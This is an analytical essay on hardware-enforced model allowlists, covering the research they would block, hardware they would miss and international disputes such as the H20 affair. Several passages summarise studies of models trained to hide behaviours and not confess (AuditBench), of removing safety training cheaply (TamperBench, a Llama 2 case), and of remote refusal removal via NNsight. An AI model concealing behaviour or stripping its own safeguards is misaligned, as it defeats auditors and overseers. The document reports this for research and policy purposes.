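The middle column slightly understates how much the allowlist would restrict research, because interpreting activations often takes another network with its own weights. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a transcoder, a network that imitates one block of a model in a more readable form, for each block it studied in Llama 3.1 8B. The training used 32 Nvidia H200 chips, and a strict allowlist would include none of the resulting transcoders.

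Some projects need nearly every row. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models in which most weights are zero, then removed every part that a given task didn't need. In one model, the part that closed quoted text in Python code consisted of 12 components and 9 connections. For a task about nested lists, they understood the mechanism well enough to predict correctly that a very long list would make the model close the brackets wrongly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

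If programs need approval too, the last row of the table affects people who have never knowingly written a chip program. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) explains that Triton, a language for writing such programs in Python, compiles them as they run and is part of PyTorch's compiler. Losing hand-written programs may matter less, since *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) gained only 4 to 5% in speed from its own.

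### Counting the altered models in one study

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, wanted to know which tools are best at exposing a model's hidden behavior. To find out, they needed models whose secrets they already knew, so they made some:

1. They chose 14 behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia in policy discussions.
2. They taught each behavior to Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations and with fictional documents describing the behavior. That made 28 models.
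3. They trained each of the 28 not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 more.
4. They repeated the process with a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B.

The total is

(28 + 56) × 2 = 168 altered models

The study also needed at least eight tools that do things an ordinary chat program doesn't. Five read or changed the model's activations. Two of these added a list of numbers at the 40th layer to push the model toward honesty or confession. The numbers differ for each model, so the 56 finished Llama models needed 112 lists. Three more tools left the activations alone but broke the chat format by forcing the first words of an answer, making the model write the user's next message, or giving it plain text to continue.

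If reviewing each model takes two experts a week, as assumed earlier, the 168 models would occupy an authority's 500 experts for about two-thirds of a week. But faster reviews wouldn't help, because the authority ought to reject these models, which Sheshadri and colleagues built to behave badly and hide it. If one passed the tests, every chip in the country would accept a model with a secret loyalty. The researchers would need permission that applies only on their own chips.

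An AI investigator then questioned each Llama model and made ten guesses at its secret. With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that look inside the model helped with some models and hurt with others, and never matched the best outside tools. (The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might make better use of them.)

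The number of altered models mattered to the result. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them. A study limited to one or two approved models could have concluded that auditing works well. An authority would want to avoid that mistake, because its own testers would be looking for hidden behavior in submitted models.

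Other studies need far more models, or need them for much less work:

- Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well 21 open models keep their safeguards under nine kinds of attack, with 40 trials of each. Eight of the attacks change weights, so the study could produce up to 6,720 altered models, or 27 weeks of work for the 500 experts. Every model failed badly under at least one attack, including five that researchers had specially hardened.
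- O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data gives a model safeguards that are hard to undo. They released 18 models of 6.9 billion weights each, so this work needs a training exemption as well.
- *The Ignition Index* (2026) examined 19 snapshots from the training of each of two models, which took about 40 chip-hours. Putting all 38 snapshots through the hour-long test on eight chips described earlier would take 304.

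### How much academic work depends on open weights

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used one family of models used an open one, as did 87.2% of those that used several. Across both groups, about 72% of some 45,000 papers used an open model. Qwen, a Chinese family, appeared in 22.0% of the papers that used one family and 62.1% of those that used several, so a ban on Chinese models alone would disrupt a great deal of research.

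An allowlist that included the original Qwen would leave many of these papers unaffected, because they use the model without altering it. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the work at risk. It estimates that 20,700 papers in 2023 customized a large pretrained model, for example by fine-tuning it. That count covers every kind of large pretrained model, most of them for images. Scientists customized 40% of the open models they adopted and 18% of the closed ones.

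Much of this work runs on modest hardware. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Many of the chips are shared. According to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), the GPUs at Australian universities mostly run AI, but chemists and astronomers use them too. If the restriction covered non-AI programs, these scientists would need approval to run theirs.

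Some academics would hardly notice an allowlist. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) supports open models in principle, partly because a university can run them without sending data to a company, but says the best closed models are more useful in practice for theoretical physics.

These figures show how much research is exposed. Nobody has measured how much an allowlist would stop, because nobody has imposed one.

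The larger claim, that restricting open weights could make AI less safe, is a prediction. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from April 2026, argues that if people lose access to open models and get no supervised alternative, many will turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where authorities see less of what they do. Its evidence includes a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This evidence shows that people evade rules, but it doesn't compare the harm with and without a restriction, and none of it concerns researchers. The paper supports some hardware controls. It proposes that chips keep signed records of large training runs without limiting what anyone can train, and warns that governments could use stronger controls to watch legitimate research.

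Losing outside testers is a more direct danger to safety. People know how cheaply safeguards can be removed because researchers have removed them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200. An allowlist would have blocked that experiment, whose result is part of the case for an allowlist.

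### Ways to let researchers through

| Accommodation | Whom it leaves out | What researchers must disclose | How it could help misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted research chips | People whose institution has none | Who holds each chip, and where | Owners lose, lend or sell chips |
| Licensed laboratories | Small universities and independent researchers | Staff and projects | An insider runs a forbidden model |
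| Remote access to a model's internals | People who write chip programs or can't share their data | Every experiment, before publication | A user removes the safeguards remotely |
| Researcher credentials | Hobbyists and people between jobs | Identity and affiliation | Holders sell credentials or thieves steal them |
| Exemption for small models | People who study what only large models do | The model's size or training history | Small models become dangerous |

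Giving academics unrestricted chips would preserve every operation in the first table. But if 10,000 academics had four each, there would be 40,000 such chips, and a thief would need only one to run gpt-oss-120b.

Licensing laboratories would keep the chips in fewer places but would favor institutions that already do well. Researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* Universities already have access procedures that licensing could build on. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found twelve academic clusters that require a peer-reviewed proposal and nine that need only a request. But licensing would also limit who can check results. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models so that others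 could test new tools on them, and under this arrangement only licensed laboratories could run them.

Credentials tied to a university post would have excluded some of the AuditBench team. Four of its eleven authors, including the first, list only a fellowship program at Anthropic. A looser rule would admit them but create more credentials to steal. If each of the 20,700 papers that customized a model in 2023 had required one credential, and one in 1,000 had leaked, about 20 leaked credentials would have been in circulation after a year.

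Remote access is the most interesting option because it already exists. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that hosts open models, including one with 405 billion weights, and lets researchers change what happens inside them. Researchers write ordinary PyTorch code, and a tool called NNsight turns it into a list of operations and where in the model to apply them. NDIF's server runs these operations on a model it has already loaded and returns only the values the researcher asked for. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues increase the activations of three neurons while a model completes the phrase "The truth is the", and the model produces a word like "lie".

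The size of the data isn't a serious obstacle. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) saved about 3 terabytes, mostly activations, from models it ran locally. Downloading that much from a remote service would take about seven hours at a gigabit per second.

This would fit an allowlist fairly well. The authority could approve one server program, and hundreds of researchers could use it on approved weights. But NNsight supports weight updates and training loops, so a user could remove a model's refusals and then ask it for help with a crime. NDIF could forbid weight updates, which would rule out the AuditBench models, or inspect the requests, which would mean reading scientists' unpublished ideas.

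For closed models, remote access could give researchers more than they have now. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that outside evaluators could work with a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer would still take a risk, because activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

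### Restricting only the most dangerous models

Defenders of an allowlist can reply that it needn't affect most of this work if it covers only dangerously powerful models. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* makes this concession, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise supports limits on openness only where there is a credible threat of misuse.

Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights. They estimate that scientists had adopted models with 100 billion or more weights fewer than 10,000 times in total by then. Interpretability researchers also favor small models. In a survey of 184 papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%.

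But part of the reason is cost, which is falling. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents a new method for training "lenses", which translate a model's activations into provisional predictions of the next word. Earlier lenses had been trained only for models of up to 20 billion weights. The new method trains up to 98.4% fewer weights per lens, which should make lenses practical for larger models. Researchers have also begun to use the biggest open models. Kimi models appeared in about 3% of the papers that Dunivin counted for early 2026.

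*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that findings from small models aren't guaranteed to hold for large ones, but reports an encouraging case in which trends from small models roughly predicted the behavior of one with 8 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb, training that model took about 6.5 × 10²² operations, so an exemption for training runs below 10²³ would just cover it. But a 70-billion-weight model like the one in AuditBench passes that level after only 240 billion tokens of training. Some abilities can't be studied in small models at all, such as planning ahead without writing the plan down, which is the subject of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

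Exempting smaller models would not help research on the dangerous models themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that judging the worst an open model could do requires studying it after malicious fine-tuning. Tests on a smaller model would not show what that particular model can do without its safeguards.

Such studies are probably few enough for licensed laboratories and remote services to handle, so combining these with a high threshold would spare most research. The remaining researchers would need permission from a body with a stake in their results. An authority that has approved a model has little reason to license the team most likely to find a backdoor in it, so a separate body should decide which researchers get access.

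## Hardware the allowlist would not reach

Most hardware would be outside an allowlist without any authority having chosen to exempt it, as one would have for research chips. A rule for chip makers changes only the chips they make afterwards, so accelerators already in data centers would stay as they are. Gaming cards, laptops, phones and ordinary processors probably would too. Any manufacturer that ignored the rule would keep making unrestricted chips.

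### Counting devices and counting computing power

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025. None of those chips enforces an allowlist.

The number of chips is a poor measure of their computing power, because some are far faster than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts them to H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. In one quarter of early 2024, Amazon shipped an estimated 250,000 of its older chips, equivalent to only 48,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s. By January 2026, the world's stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

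These figures leave out consumer devices, which are far more numerous. People buy more than a billion phones and over 200 million personal computers a year. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a phone performs 20 trillion, a billion phones match 10 million H100s, or two-thirds of the data-center stock. But the phones have little memory, slow connections and a billion different owners, so nobody could use them as a data center, and what a single device can run matters more than the total.

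| Hardware | Rough number | Computing power | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center accelerators already sold | 20 million by late 2025 | Over 15 million H100 equivalents | gpt-oss-120b on one 80-gigabyte chip, Kimi K3 on about eighteen |
| Accelerators from Huawei, if it stayed outside the scheme | About 6% of AI chips in 2025 | Probably a smaller share, since many are slower | The same models, on more chips if each has less memory |
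| Gaming cards | Tens of millions sold a year | Up to about 40% of an H100 each | Models with up to about 40 billion weights |
| Phones and laptops with AI processors | Over a billion sold a year | A few percent of an H100 each, at most | Models with a few billion weights, or more on laptops with a lot of memory |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | At least one in every computer | Low | Any model that fits in memory, but slowly |

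### Waiting for the old chips to matter less

The world is adding AI chips so quickly that the old ones soon become a small part of the total. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose installed capacity grows at that rate too, every new chip enforces the allowlist, and nobody retires an old one. After t years,

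unrestricted share = 1 / 2.5ᵗ

Starting from 15 million H100 equivalents, this gives:

| Years after the rule starts | Total capacity | Unrestricted capacity | Unrestricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 15 million | 100% |
| 1 | 37.5 million | 15 million | 40% |
| 2 | 94 million | 15 million | 16% |
| 3 | 234 million | 15 million | 6.4% |

The third column never changes. If those chips were all H100s, they could hold more than 800,000 copies of Kimi K3 in the third year, just as on the first day.

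The example applies Epoch AI's growth rate for new capacity to the whole stock. That makes little difference now, because most of the stock is recent, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts total capacity growth at 2.6-fold in a year. But growth may slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, though they aren't statistically significant. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, unrestricted chips would still make up 30% of the total after three years.

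The assumption that every new chip would comply is also optimistic. If manufacturers outside the scheme supplied 6% of new capacity each year, the unrestricted share after three years would be 12% instead of 6.4%, and it would never fall below 6%. The 6% figure is Huawei's share of chips in 2025, used here as a stand-in for its share of capacity. The unrestricted amount would grow over those three years from 15 million H100 equivalents to about 28 million.

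Old chips eventually break or become too expensive to run, but Epoch AI expects these retirements to have little effect on the total stock, since AI chips generally last several years and most are new. Half of the leading designs since 2017 were still being used to train frontier models 3.9 years after release, and chips stay in wide use after that. An owner who upgrades may sell the old chips cheaply to a smaller company, where an inspector is less likely to look.

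The delay before the rule takes effect could matter more than any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that meter their own computation, and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is similar to Petrie and Aarne's estimate for the guarantee processor. An allowlist would need at least as much new hardware.

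Chip makers would sell unrestricted chips throughout the development period. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock would be four times as large after 18 months and 39 times as large after four years. Such growth may well not last four years, but even half of it would leave far more unrestricted hardware than exists today.

### What people could do with the uncovered hardware

Turnover works best against mass deployment. A company that wants to offer a forbidden model to millions of customers needs many chips and has to compete with companies using newer ones. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. After three years, a company still using the old chips would need about 2.7 times as much electricity for the same work. Its advertising would also make it easy to find.

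A government program needs far less hardware. If a state set aside 100,000 H100s before the rule began, they would be 0.04% of world capacity in the third year of the example. The state might not need to stockpile in advance, because chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total.

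China can also make its own AI chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That would be a serious disadvantage in competing to train the best model, but it is still far more than the roughly eighteen chips one copy of Kimi K3 needs. An allowlist on other companies' chips could therefore slow a state program by denying it the newest hardware, but couldn't prevent one.

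A gaming card may be enough for one malicious user. An August 2025 comparison by Epoch AI put consumer hardware 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The best card in the comparison was Nvidia's RTX 5090, on which it covered models with up to 40 billion weights, according to a copy of the results on Longterm Wiki. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that maximum size takes up 20 gigabytes, and the card has 32 gigabytes of memory.

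A larger model can run without any graphics card. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits easily in a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory. It uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token, and in the published format they amount to roughly 5 gigabytes. If the CPU can read 80 gigabytes a second from memory, the upper limit on its speed is

80 ÷ 5 = 16 tokens a second

That is about three times as fast as the reader in the earlier example, who read 300 tokens a minute. It would be fast enough for one person, though far too slow to serve thousands of customers. So even if every GPU enforced an allowlist, a patient criminal could run a stripped-down gpt-oss-120b on a desktop.

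The largest open models are still too big for home computers. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about 1.4 terabytes. A restriction on data-center chips could limit the use of these models for a while, though perhaps not for long. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Models that fit on one gaming card are probably further behind.

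Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. If the 6-to-12-month lag on consumer hardware still held and applied to hacking, a gaming card could run a comparable model between October 2026 and April 2027. Both conditions are doubtful, but keeping the large models off unapproved chips looks likely to delay the spread of their capabilities by months rather than decades.

### Dealing with chips already sold

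The most thorough remedy would be to replace them. Baker and colleagues give a sense of the cost by supposing that 4 million H100s turn out to be insecure and need replacing at $30,000 each:

4 million × $30,000 = $120 billion

They chose 4 million because one study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-center GPUs in 2023. The stock is now much larger. Replacing 15 million H100s at the same price would cost $450 billion. Replacing the same capacity with newer chips would cost less, because they do more work per dollar. But factories already can't keep up with demand, so making the replacements would delay other buyers' orders.

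It helps that five companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A government could negotiate with them and offer to buy back everyone else's unrestricted chips. The other 29% is about 4.4 million of the world's 15 million H100 equivalents, which would cost about $130 billion at $30,000 each.

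A voluntary buyback of unrestricted chips would mostly attract owners who didn't mind the restriction. Smugglers or criminals who wanted unrestricted chips would keep them, and those chips would become more valuable as the supply shrank. A compulsory buyback would require first finding out who has the chips.

Registration could provide that information. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and ownership of a random sample of chips at every stage from the factory to their destruction. They think this might work retroactively for many existing chips. Registration would suit the five large owners, who have records and premises to inspect. But a registry would miss smuggled chips that their owners don't report, and registering a chip doesn't restrict which models it can run.

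Retrofits could go further without replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues discuss network taps and sensors that measure things like power use. Keeping the margin of error small might require a device for every data-center chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but would miss more. The strongest taps would also require changes to the hardware that connects the chips, which is proprietary and often in the same package as the chip.

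Taps and sensors only detect violations, and a tap on the links between chips might record nothing useful when a model such as gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip. An engineer could make old chips refuse a model by sealing the whole server in a tamper-proof enclosure with its own check. That could work in a large data center under inspection, but someone with a server in a garage would have to adopt it voluntarily.

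Firmware updates are the cheapest option because they need no new hardware. Even if chip makers could add the check that way, owners would have to install the update, and those with something to hide would not. Makers could require the new firmware for future software, as proposed for CUDA in the 2026 forum post, but anyone content to keep running today's open models with today's software could skip the update for as long as the chip lasted. Updated chips would still have the weaknesses of hardware not designed for this purpose.

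### Limiting new consumer chips

A government could try to close the gap domestically by requiring new gaming cards to check models too. But telling weights from other numbers would be as hard for a gaming card as for any other chip, and Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its gaming cards didn't last.

A simpler rule would limit the memory on each card. A card with 16 gigabytes could hold a model of at most about 30 billion weights at 4 bits each. People who edit video or design buildings would lose useful hardware, and an evader could put two cards in one computer. The rule would also have to limit ordinary memory, since the desktop in the earlier example needs no card. A ban on computers with 128 gigabytes of memory would affect many people who have never run a language model.

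Phones would be easier to restrict in one respect, because companies such as Apple already control which apps run on them. Apple could require every app to run only approved models. But phones can run only the smallest models, and desktop computers would remain unrestricted.

Limits on new devices would also leave old ones unrestricted. The turnover example assumed 2.5-fold growth, but sales of gaming cards and desktops are not growing that fast each year, so existing consumer hardware would remain a substantial part of the total for much longer.

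### Why verification proposals exempt small holdings

Most proposals for checking agreements between governments deliberately leave small amounts of hardware alone. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of chips but say that hundreds of thousands might be more practical. Their plan for tracing chips from the factory could exempt people who own only a few.

They have two main reasons for not checking small users. First, it would be intrusive, since it would mean monitoring small companies and perhaps home computers. They consider a limit on government overreach a possible advantage of their approach. Second, methods that rely on random samples and approximate measurements can't easily distinguish a small violation from noise. If a sensor's estimate for a 10,000-chip data center is off by 1%, the error equals 100 chips, enough to hold five copies of Kimi K3.

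Small holdings also pose little threat if the aim is to stop people from training frontier models. MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring only for clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year and need five years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which the treaty bans training.

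The same exemption has very different consequences for running models. Sixteen H100s could run sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b. Their 1,280 gigabytes of memory are slightly too little for Kimi K3, but the threshold is based on computing speed, not memory. Sixteen H200s are about as fast and have over 2,200 gigabytes, so they could hold the whole model.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous. They suggest that on-chip checks or network taps might cover small deployments too, for example by keeping a model's weights encrypted so that only chips with the check can read them. Encryption could contain a model whose weights have never leaked, but not Qwen or Kimi K3, because people already have unencrypted copies.

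Owners could also combine many small holdings of chips. Baker and colleagues count chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, even if they are in different places, and suggest lowering the thresholds for individual checks so that several small violations can't add up to a large one. A network of thousands of consumer devices would be harder to deal with because it would undermine any check that focuses on AI chips. However, running such a network would probably take many accomplices, and one of them might reveal it.

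Any exemption based on a number of chips also allows more computing power over time. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so in four years 16 new chips could do as much as about 100 do today, and models will probably need less computation for the same results. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent people from using a given amount of computing power or AI capability. They want verification to focus on the newest capabilities, so that governments can prepare defenses before these spread to everyone. If preparing defenses takes longer than expected, governments could slow the production of AI hardware itself, which they describe as a costly option.

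## Whether states and chip makers would accept the restriction

To cover most of the world's new chips, an allowlist would need the consent of governments that distrust each other and of companies that would rather sell unrestricted hardware. A government that agrees some models are too dangerous to run could still object to who keeps the list.

If American chips in Brazilian hospitals ran only models that a US agency had signed, the agency could refuse to sign a model from a Brazilian university. It could approve American companies' updates in a day and Brazilian ones in three months, so that hospitals gradually switched to American products. If approvals also depended on three-day licenses, the agency could stop renewing them during a trade dispute, and every hospital's model would stop within three days.

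A chip that accepted permanent signatures would keep running every model already approved, so the threat of a sudden cut-off comes from the licenses rather than the list of approved models. Foreign governments therefore have most reason to fear the licenses, which revocation depends on.

Many countries already depend on foreign computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs to rent. A foreign developer can also withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did worldwide in June 2026 after the Commerce Department's letter. A country can partly avoid this dependence by downloading a small open-weight model and running it on its own servers. A foreign-held allowlist would remove that option on any server whose chips enforced it.

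### Backdoors, vetoes and hijackings

Objections to foreign control of chips combine three fears that need different remedies:

- A hidden backdoor is a secret way for the chip's maker, or the maker's government, to spy on the chip or disable it.
- A foreign veto is a mechanism that everyone knows about, but another country decides what it permits.
- A hijacking happens when an attacker seizes a legitimate mechanism, for example by stealing the signing key.

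Proving that the chips have no backdoor wouldn't help the Brazilian hospitals, because the American agency would be using the system as designed. Even an authority that everyone trusted could have its signing key stolen. Rohlf (2024), discussing chips that need licenses for large training runs, argues that defeating such a system should cost more with every additional chip. A system that relies on a signing key fails that test if the key is stolen, because using the key on a million chips costs little more than using it on one.

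### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sells there, and demanded that it explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed, without giving technical evidence, that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature.

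The regulator demanded answers under China's general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so it didn't need a special rule for AI chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

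Nvidia followed this in early August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the post seemed aimed at American lawmakers. In May, some of them had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking and leave room for remote kill switches later. Nvidia was thus telling one government that its chips had no such controls while urging another not to require them.

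The post compares kill switches to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The Clipper chip encrypted people's communications but let the government decrypt them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia accepts optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

The Clipper and parking brake comparisons are good arguments about hijacking and a veto, respectively, but neither does much to settle whether the H20 has a hidden backdoor. Outsiders can't inspect the whole design, so they have to rely on what Nvidia says. Buyers already trust the company in a similar way, since its chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

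Later in August the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China, including the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue. It has since also allowed sales of the more powerful H200. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s there and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. We can't tell from these figures how much the backdoor dispute cost Nvidia, because American export limits also reduced its sales. But the dispute shows that a regulator may object to a mechanism that is still only a proposal.

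### What US law would require

The Chip Security Act would track chips without restricting the models they run. Under the version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, the Commerce Department would have a year to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods: inspecting data centers, accepting companies' own statements, or having each chip send signals that reveal its location.

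The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, 2025, *Chip Security Act*). In July senators planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other bills that would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese embassy warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three bills to the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so as of December 4.

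The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirement. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking where chips are. (Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.) The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025.

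Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

A tracked chip would still run any model, so the bill falls far short of an allowlist. The bill would set a precedent for requiring chip makers to add security features for the government's benefit. It would also strengthen the complaint China's regulator made in 2025, because American law would then require the tracking that the regulator objected to.

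### What chip makers stand to gain and lose

Nvidia makes money when people run models on its chips, whoever developed the models. In July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. They included chip makers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security companies, and venture funds. None of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign, according to James (2026), *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

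This division fits the companies' commercial interests. Somebody who downloads Qwen has to buy or rent a chip but doesn't have to pay OpenAI. An allowlist that excluded many open models would reduce demand for chips and spare closed models some competition. (A company's absence from the letter doesn't show that it wants such a restriction, and OpenAI has released open models itself.)

Chip makers also risk losing buyers. Rohlf expects adversaries to use powerful chips that lack the controls, and honest buyers might do the same if they feared a foreign veto over which models they could run.

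Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips. Restricted American chips cost $300 million, and unrestricted ones that do the same work cost 40% more, or $420 million. The company expects to use the chips for four years and thinks there is a 2% chance each year that Washington will cut it off. The chance of a cut-off at some point is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Paying the extra $120 million makes sense only if a cut-off would cost more than about $1.5 billion. A company that runs a customer support model would probably buy the American chips, but an army or a national health service might not.

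Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The restriction would work against this principle, which he listed first. He also called open models important to America's freedom to innovate.

Restrictions could also bring chip makers some sales. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governments might permit more exports if they could check how buyers used the chips. Customers may put up with monitoring if that gets them the best hardware. One Nvidia partner with operations in Malaysia told Martin that he worried about the extra compliance work under new US export rules, but would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approved. But a feature that helps a chip maker get a US export license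 may also lose it sales in China.

A chip maker that restricted its chips voluntarily would risk losing customers to AMD, Google and other competitors. A law would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered. Huang told senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. But Nvidia would presumably lobby against such a law first. Senator Jim Banks said at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million fighting his earlier export bill.

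OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, seems to take the opposite position from Nvidia. In a speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he called for AI hardware with real-time kill switches, monitoring for abnormal behavior and secure ways to run code. Ho argued that software safety measures are built on the assumption that people can still shut the system down, and he wanted the hardware to ensure that they can.

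Ho was talking about stopping a misbehaving AI system, whereas Nvidia objects to an outsider stopping the owner's chips. The same circuit could do both, depending on who holds the key. If the data center's owner held it, there would be no foreign veto, but an attacker who stole it could still shut down the data center.

### Which replies answer which fear

Supporters of hardware controls have proposed several ways to make them acceptable to other countries. None of these answers all three fears.

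| Reply | Hidden backdoor | Foreign veto | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Partly | No | Partly, because more people can look for flaws |
| Joint manufacture and inspection | Mostly, if inspectors can recognize a malicious circuit | No | No |
| Shared control of keys | No | Only if rivals can't block an approval together | Mostly |
| Local signing authorities | No | Yes, if the local key works by itself | Partly, because one stolen key affects one region |
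| Reporting without refusal | No | Yes | Mostly, though an attacker could read or fake reports |

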